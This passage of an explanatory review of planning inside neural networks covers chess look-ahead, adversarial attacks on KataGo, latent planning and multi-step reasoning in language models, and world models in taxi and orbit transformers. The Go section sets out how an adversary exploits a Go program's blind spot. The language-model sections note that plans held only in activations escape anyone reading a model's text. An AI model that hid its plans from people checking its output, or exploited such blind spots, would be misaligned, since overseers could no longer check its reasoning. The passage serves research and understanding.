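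Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to this checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved.

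Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but made little difference to the weaker one. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a run on the original. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Copying the square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. They also tried the 61 squares that were not the destination of the first or third move or the site of the change. Even the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

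Information about the third move also has to travel from its destination square to the square where the network selects the first move. Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head, a unit that moves information between squares, often makes this transfer. They removed the head's connection between the two squares, which is one of about 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention layers. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move's destination 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

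All this evidence comes from hard puzzles that have one clear solution and that the network had already solved. The network may use simpler rules in quieter positions. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply went to a different square from the first move. In the example, both moves went to the same square, because the pawn took the knight.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the network's look-ahead to later moves. Information about the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, the player's own fourth, seemed close to the limit. A probe found that move's destination with low accuracy, though still better than a probe on a random network. In 609 puzzles where the network was undecided between two good moves, disturbing the third move of one line often made the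 network more likely to begin the other, which suggests that it considers both lines.

Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found responds strongly to some arrangements of squares and hardly at all to others, and it matters more when a line ends in checkmate. An outside search program applies the rules of chess to any line it examines and can look further given more time. But the network has a fixed number of layers, and its design does not guarantee that it handles every kind of line equally well.

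### Go programs that lose to weak players

Adding an outside search program doesn't make a network's judgement reliable in every position. KataGo, which combines a network with search and learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and played far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check what KataGo's network would do in any position.

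Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it. They then trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training took. This adversary exploited a weakness that KataGo also had without the rule.

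| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions per move takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. Its only effective strategy is to induce KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often revises that estimate only one move before the capture. More search helps, but the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so an error in the network's evaluation can persist even after extensive search.

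People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Playing on a public server without computer help, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. With that advantage, a human professional would beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

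In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still used a ring, but built it slightly differently.

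The developers later raised the share of such practice games to a few tenths of a per cent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attacks on networks that had received more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network. One adversary beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones, rather than using a ring. Deeper search weakens this attack more than it weakens the ring attack.

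KataGo's high average strength reflects its play in the positions that usually arise against itself or ordinary opponents. Dangerous rings are probably rare in those games, so its training gave it little chance to correct the error. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Average strength is a poor guide to results against an opponent who can look for weak points. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

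## Planning ahead inside language models before any words are written

The Sokoban network holds its plan in its activations, not in words. A language model might similarly choose a word or idea before writing the text that leads up to it. This is latent planning, which some researchers call implicit planning. It matters to anyone who checks a model by reading its output, because a plan held only in activations would not appear in the text.

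### Two conditions

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that suit the later one.

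Their main example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, continues with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet written. If a representation of "accountant" is already active and makes the model write "an", both conditions hold.

A probe that read "accountant" from the activations would not be enough to show that the model was planning. The model might represent the word and still write "a", the more common article, instead of "an". Smaller Qwen-3 models make a similar mistake with verbs. If there are two dogs and one leaves, they can work out that the answer is 1, but they write "there are 1 dog". A probe could also probably predict many future tokens of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though there is nothing to plan.

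Hanna and Ameisen show the problem with an experiment on stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3 8B the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually it didn't change at all.

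On the article task, the models received descriptions of 458 professions and objects. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always wrote "a". Accuracy on words that need "an" rose with size and passed 80 per cent only at 14 billion weights. The size needed depends on the task. The model with 8 billion weights always chose correctly between "is" and "are", but no model was right on more than about 60 per cent of the Spanish nouns that need "la".

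Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activation by five made "an" more likely in cases where the model had failed, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect when the planned word needed "a". A model that writes "a teacher" may therefore not have planned anything, since "a" is its default article.

### Choosing the rhyme first

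Writing a rhyme can require planning further ahead than choosing between "a" and "an", which depends only on the next word. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using the tracing method they had applied to addition, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

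The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", by activating features for comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model led up to "habit" with different words. They could also make the model plan for a word that didn't rhyme. After a first line about boxes of books, they activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem, and the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word, either "rabbit" or "green", 70 per cent of the time.

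In the carrot poem, these changes affected the last word only when made at the line-break token, which is good evidence that the model chose the word there. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Three studies of open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, so three studies in 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models. Their conclusions seem to conflict.

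Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They changed the rhyme by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one token. To steer from rhymes with "sing" to rhymes with "light", they compared first lines of each kind and added

v = 1.5 × (average h for "light" lines − average h for "sing" lines)

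where h stands for the activations at the chosen token. In one couplet, the model's own second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering it became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the last word of each second line the models had written and asked the model to supply it without seeing the first line. If the earlier words were chosen to set up a rhyme, the model should often produce a word with that rhyme anyway. All the models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, though weaker in the small ones.

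Hanna and Ameisen also studied couplets but found little backward planning. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for the original rhyme's sound and turned up those for a different rhyme. Larger Qwen-3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which shows some forward planning. They then removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, and kept steering the model while it filled the gap. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the steered line's earlier words had apparently done little to prepare for it.

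The traces suggest that Qwen-3 writes most of a couplet's second line with little planning. Near the end, features that signal an approaching line ending cause attention to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. In a minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B seems to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models hold the rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe could predict the rhyming word well from the activations at the line break. To test whether the models use this information, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fear", copied some of its activations into a run where the line ended in "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear".

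| Second lines that took the new rhyme (%) | Activations copied at the last word | Activations copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

These figures come from copying the activations of all layers at once. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time, the effect at Gemma-3-27B's line break peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33 (95 per cent confidence interval: 48 to 78 per cent). In that model, copying at the last word works in the early layers until around layer 30, where copying at the line break begins to work.

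Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Copying only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, which was about 90 per cent of the peak effect. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of first lines, but a larger steering experiment showed the same pattern.

### Why the studies disagree

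The researchers largely agree about where the information is and disagree mostly about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2.

Maar and colleagues treat successful steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning. But changing the activations for "fright" into those for "fear" may simply make the model behave as if the line had ended in "fear". This would change the rhyme even in a model that attended back to that word only when it had to produce the rhyme. Successful steering at the line break is harder to explain this way, because the line break has no sound to rhyme with. Ma and Rui's test of where a plan is located is therefore stricter, but they did not test whether the plan shapes the middle of the next line. Qwen and Llama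 might still prepare for a rhyme by repeatedly attending to the last word of the first line.

The tests of backward planning also differ. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, and a line could pass just by ending with a short phrase such as "in the" before "night". Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. Their test may be too strict, because they were still steering the model towards the new rhyme, and that steering could have produced the rhyme after almost any words. When they stopped steering, the original rhyme came back about 60 per cent of the time after a steered line and nearly always after an original one. That looks like backward planning, but they had selected couplets that already rhymed, which inflates the figure for original lines.

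The two studies found different effects of model size for a similar reason. Maar and colleagues found that steering models towards "heart" instead of "eye" made "a" more common and "an" less common in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen required a model to choose the right article without help. In a small model, the planned word could influence the article, but too weakly to overcome the habit of writing "a".

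The evidence suggests that in many language models, an upcoming word influences the words just before it, and that a few models choose a rhyme at the line break. There is clear evidence that Haiku plans whole lines around their endings in some poems, and much weaker evidence that Qwen-3 does.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model can also reason in several steps without writing them down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They traced its computation and found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. They also found a shortcut to Austin that operates alongside these two steps.

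To check that the Texas step mattered, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced. This is multi-step reasoning, but it doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, because the model writes nothing between the prompt and the answer that it could adapt to fit "Austin".

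Whether a model can combine two facts without writing out its reasoning depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts so that the models could not have memorised the combined answer. The models could not combine two invented facts learned from separate documents unless they wrote out their reasoning. For example, if one document named a woman's husband and another gave his birthplace, they could not say directly where her husband was born. They could combine facts without written reasoning when both appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one was a real fact from their original training.

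More recent models do better with real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

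### How many steps fit in one pass

Questions about facts test both reasoning and knowledge. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a puzzle that requires no knowledge and has no obvious shortcut. It can be pictured as a railway map with several lines running from a central station, each with the same number of stops. The model receives a list of the connections between neighbouring stops and the name of one terminus, and must name the first stop on the way there. All the lines look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections, for example backwards from the terminus. With five lines, guessing is right 20 per cent of the time.

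Xu and colleagues trained or prompted each model to answer in a single forward pass, and increased the number of stops until the model did no better than guessing.

| Model | How it learned the puzzle | Most stops handled |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

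A model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one of the line counts tested, so GPT-5.4 might still get many seven-stop puzzles wrong. Larger models handled extra lines much better than extra stops. They failed some small puzzles with long lines but easily solved larger puzzles with short lines.

The limit seems to come mainly from what models can discover during training. Models trained only on puzzles with six, seven or eight stops did no better than guessing, but models trained on five stops could solve some puzzles with up to eight. Training gives a model useful feedback only if it completes every step correctly, so a half-working method isn't rewarded. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers practised on short and long problems together and learned to handle at least 15 steps in one pass. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out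 each step, the models solved puzzles with twenty stops, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

### Three minutes of human work

A broader measurement uses horizon length, the longest task a system completes at a stated success rate. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises *Think Fast* (2026), which tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without a chain of thought. Its 43 sets of questions covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and other subjects. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of success rate against the time a person needs, and found the time at which the curve reached 50 per cent.

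GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that the model o3-mini needed to solve it. On that scale, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

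These estimates could be too high or too low. Some human times were measured, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the others. Some questions test recall, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone. But models trained to reason in writing may perform unusually badly when forced to answer immediately, and Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

The three-minute and seven-step figures measure different things. A person might spend three minutes on a calculation whose parts a network can do at the same time. In the railway puzzle, each step needs the result of the one before, so doing several at once is much harder. A long horizon on mixed questions therefore doesn't show that a model can follow a long chain of dependent steps in its activations.

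### Longer tasks

Planning a rhyme is easier than planning a long task. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The model had to reach only one word, and many lines could lead to it. If it couldn't make the line end on that word, it could usually pick another rhyme. In Sokoban, a bad push may be impossible to recover from, and success with couplets is weak evidence of how reliably a model would avoid one.

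A model that plans in one kind of text does not necessarily plan in another. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing articles and writing couplets, and suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that matter most for predicting text. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little to answering questions. The Sokoban network, by contrast, uses one set of kernels to build the plan for every level.

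But a model that can plan only a short way ahead within one pass can still produce a long plan by writing out its steps, as the models did in the twenty-stop puzzles.

Different training might also let models plan further ahead. When a model learns from existing text, it is given the right next word even if it failed to prepare for it. A model that chose "a" before "accountant" would see "an" and continue as if it had planned correctly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan, because they have to continue from their own mistakes. The rhyme experiments covered open models with up to 70 billion weights and one small commercial model from 2024, so the largest current models may plan further than these did.

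## Internal maps of an environment and how they fail

Whether a network plans in its activations or by writing out steps, it has to work out what each action would do. To reject "drive, load, unload" in the Paris to London task, for example, it needs a rule of the form

next state = f(state, action)

Researchers call the states and this rule together a world model. A chess program searches using rules that a person wrote, but a network that learns from examples has to learn its own version, as the Sokoban network did with its kernels. For a taxi, the states are positions, the actions are turns and the rule is a street map. Two groups of researchers studied the same taxi network and reached different conclusions about whether it had learned the map.

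### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and the 9,846 streets between them. Each route listed a starting intersection, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as north or southwest. The training data included no map. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points in real taxi records, and another from similar routes with random traffic delays added. A third learned from 91 million random walks, with the last intersection of each walk listed as its destination.

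All three networks seemed to have learned the street map. Nearly 100 per cent of their top-ranked turns were legal, meaning that a street led in that direction. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between 97 per cent of new pairs of intersections.

But legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

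They therefore designed a test of longer sequences, called compression. It uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so any series of turns that is legal after one is also legal after the other. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route. The network passed only if it gave every step of those continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the second route.

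Another test forced the taxi to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the test replaced the network's choice with the legal turn the network ranked lowest. The taxi always had a way to reach its destination within 100 moves.

| Training routes | Compression tests passed (%) | Valid rides, no detours (%) | Detours at 1% of steps | Detours at 10% of steps | Detours at 75% of steps |
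|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 5 | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 51 |

Forcing the network trained on shortest routes to make a wrong turn at one step in a hundred caused a third of its rides to fail. Its training had included no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, whereas a navigation program with a map would plan a new route.

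Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 rides between random pairs of intersections. Starting with a map that had no streets, their program followed each ride and drew in the real street wherever one existed. When the network turned where there was no street, the program added a false one, up to half a mile long, to whichever intersection let the ride continue furthest. The map from the random-walk network included streets that started northwest but led east, and streets that would have needed flyovers.

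To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". But the check covered only isolated errors. A network with a correct map could also lose track of its position and make several turns in a row that would have been correct from a different intersection.

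### The map inside the network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network. They first looked for a representation of each intersection. For intersection v, they calculated

u_v = (average h when the taxi is at v) − (average h over all positions)

where h stands for the 1,600 activations that a layer holds for one token. This gives every intersection its own direction in the space of activations, which they call a feature. By comparing activations on new rides with the averages, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

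They then tested whether the network uses these features. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the activations to

h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

In 200 trials, the network made the move that was right for T 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without the change, and it did so 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the features of random intersections.

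The network had also learned where the streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues activated the feature for one intersection, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's feature grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. A planner needs this rule to get from a state and an action to the next state.

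The network tracks the taxi by updating its recent positions. When the researchers erased the position information stored at earlier steps, their accuracy at reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent on rides of about 30 moves. When they kept the last six positions and erased only the earlier ones, accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

The network chooses among legal turns using two dimensions of its activations, which encode the direction from the taxi to its destination with a typical error of 18 degrees. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded direction, the taxi went roughly in the new direction. When they removed this encoding, the taxi reached only 23 per cent of destinations between 18 and 32 moves away, down from 94 per cent, though more than 99 per cent of its moves were still legal. These mechanisms choose one turn at a time, unlike a person who traces a whole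 route on a map before setting off.

### How the taxi gets lost

The intersection features overlap. There are 4,516 of them, and 90 per cent of their variation lies in just 244 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. On average, a feature is at an angle of 48 degrees to its nearest neighbour. If the signal for the true intersection has strength s, the reading for another intersection at angle θ is

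s cos θ + noise

At 48 degrees, a signal of 300 for the true intersection also produces a reading of about 200 for its neighbour. Noise would have to add about 100 to the neighbour's reading to make it look like the taxi's position. If the signal weakens to 150, noise of about 50 would be enough.

Many such mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. If the network confuses two of them, its next move will still be legal, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the error.

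The serious failures occur mostly on long rides. In a stress test, Beckmann and colleagues tested the network on rides between random pairs of intersections, typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network reached the destination on 81 per cent of rides and made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent. The position signal became much weaker when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. This condition was met in 0.1 per cent of states in rides like those in training and 5.4 per cent of states in the stress test. Those states accounted for 57.4 per cent of the stress-test failures in which the taxi left the street map.

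Detours create similar conditions. When three quarters of steps were forced turns, the network made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent of rides. A single forced turn didn't noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated ones kept the taxi far from its destination on long, improbable routes.

Overlap between features explains only some of the errors. In about half of the illegal moves under stress, the network either mistook its position for an intersection with a similar feature or got the position right but was influenced by the features of other intersections. In another 29 per cent, the strongest wrong feature barely overlapped with the right one, and that share rose to 49 per cent under detours. A weak position signal seems to be the more general cause, and overlap makes its effects worse.

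To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal by adding the correct intersection's feature after every move.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides with no illegal move | 91.5 | 97.3 |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1 | 71.9 |
| Compression tests passed | 52.4 | 69.1 |

(The 63.1 per cent is higher than the 51 per cent that Vafa and colleagues measured, with a standard error of 5 points.) The improvement shows that the network could use its map better when it had a clearer signal of its location. But the repair needs an outside program that already knows the taxi's position, and more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed.

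The compression test also measured something different from what its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the test because the network got lost during the continuation. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination from a few moves away to more than 60, the share of pairs that passed fell from 98 to 17 per cent.

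### A good map and poor navigation

The two studies agree about how the random-walk network behaves. Vafa and colleagues were right that its legal turns on ordinary rides made it look more reliable than it was, and their tests exposed failures that would matter to a user. But they inferred from the network's bad routes that its internal map was bad, and Beckmann and colleagues showed that a network can have a good map and still lose track of its position.

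For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the original conclusion is better supported. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the position for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. Those figures depend partly on the method, since a trained probe read positions from one of these networks much more accurately than the averages did. In the causal test, which is stronger evidence, changing the represented position usually produced the right move for 15 and 17 per cent of intersections, compared with 94 per cent in the random-walk network. Both networks had a working compass, but the one that found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time seems to have done so with a poor map.

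Networks probably learn the map better from random walks because these include turns that a sensible driver would avoid. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on random games passed 98 per cent of compression tests and one trained on championship games passed none.

Networks with about equally accurate maps can differ in reliability. A smaller network trained on the same random walks represented intersections about as accurately as the large one, but it lost its place about a third as often and completed 77.5 per cent of rides with detours. The smaller network had gone through the training data six times and the large one only once, which may explain the difference.

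All of this evidence comes from small networks and one city, where a given turn always has the same result. Other researchers have also had little time to check the newer study. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training on more long rides far from the destination could help, but they did not test this.

### Planets and gravity

A similar dispute concerns physics. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force

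F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means an exact match). The researchers then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its force predictions. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities,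 the same search found Newton's law every time.

They also trained copies of the network on 100 small sets of examples, each with an invented quantity calculated from those masses, positions and velocities. If the network had organised orbits in Newton's terms, the copies should have given similar answers for systems in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

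A weakness of the method is that further training changes the network the researchers want to examine. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this training can corrupt what a network has learned about physics.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than those for distant ones, and the network never fully learned their order. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone the force.

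Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. With the last 100 positions as input, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the results were reversed, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

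next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends on the distance from the sun.

This shows that how researchers present the data can determine which method a transformer learns. It doesn't show that the original network had learned Newton's law. The new task was also easier because the sun's pull at a given distance was the same in every system. If the sun's mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out the acceleration. The evidence also comes only from probes, not causal interventions.

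On familiar orbits, the networks that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, predicted positions far ahead more accurately than those that represented the force, because using many past positions reduces the effect of noise. But if a second star passed nearby, a planet's path would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned the force law to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

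## What written reasoning adds, and whether it shows the method used

The taxi network had to hold its position in its activations, and on long rides the signal faded. A language model can write its position down and read it back. Writing also gives the model more forward passes, and so more steps of computation. The text can help the model reach an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it, even though it looks like such a description.

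### Why a single pass runs out of steps

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 1 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then 4, then 1, then 2. If a model writes "3, 4, 1, 2" as it goes, each step is easy because it needs only the last number written and the next swap. A hundred swaps would take a hundred steps, but no step would be harder than the first.

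A model that answers immediately has to follow every swap in one forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. It can save layers by combining neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps together move whatever is in position 1 to position 4, and the last two move whatever is in position 4 to position 2, so the ball ends up in position 2. If the model combines swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, four swaps take two rounds, eight take three and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence still needs more rounds than the model's layers can carry out.

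Some long problems avoid this limit. To work out where a dial points after a hundred turns, a network can add up all the turns at once, because their order makes no difference. When cups are swapped, the order does matter, but a problem with four cups or fewer can still be broken into a fixed number of sums. Nobody knows how to do this for five or more cups, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

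He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a similar problem. Each move rearranged five objects, and the network had to name the final arrangement out of 60 possibilities. Without written steps, networks with two layers could follow up to about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. This is far more than one move per layer, so they were probably combining moves. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after every move scored 100 per cent on lists of up to 128 moves, the longest tested. With filler in place of the written steps, the score fell to about one in 60, the same as guessing.

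### How many written steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it writes before it answers. They call this number t(n), where n is the length of the problem in tokens. The first row of the table comes from earlier work, some of it their own.

| Tokens written | With a 1,000-token problem | What transformers can solve |
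|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
| About log n | About 10 | At most the problems a computer can solve with a tiny working memory (L) |
| About n | About 1,000 | Any problem that needs only a fixed number of states, such as tracking five cups |
| Any fixed power of n | A million for n² | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n (P) |

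Written reasoning adds little if the number of tokens grows only logarithmically with the input length, n, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete reasoning problem where that many tokens would help. A transformer with this limit still can't tell in general whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets, but one that writes about n² tokens can.

Their main positive result is that a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. In symbols,

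TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

If a Turing machine can solve a problem in about t(n) steps on an input of length n, some transformer can solve it by writing t(n) tokens. A Turing machine can in turn reproduce everything the transformer does in roughly t(n)² + n² steps, so written reasoning can't take a transformer beyond what ordinary computers can do.

These results depend on several assumptions. The limits apply to transformers whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The claims that particular problems are out of reach also rest on unproven conjectures that most computer scientists accept, such as that TC⁰ does not contain every problem of the five-cup kind. The positive results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps assume an idealised transformer whose attention averages over some tokens and ignores the rest completely, and whose rescaling step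 is more flexible than usual.

The results also describe only how the required number of steps grows with problem length. A large enough network can solve every cup problem up to some length in one pass, so we can't use the theorems to predict whether a particular model will fail at 20 swaps or at 200. A million tokens of reasoning for a 1,000-token problem would often take too much computation to be useful.

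### Methods that training does not find

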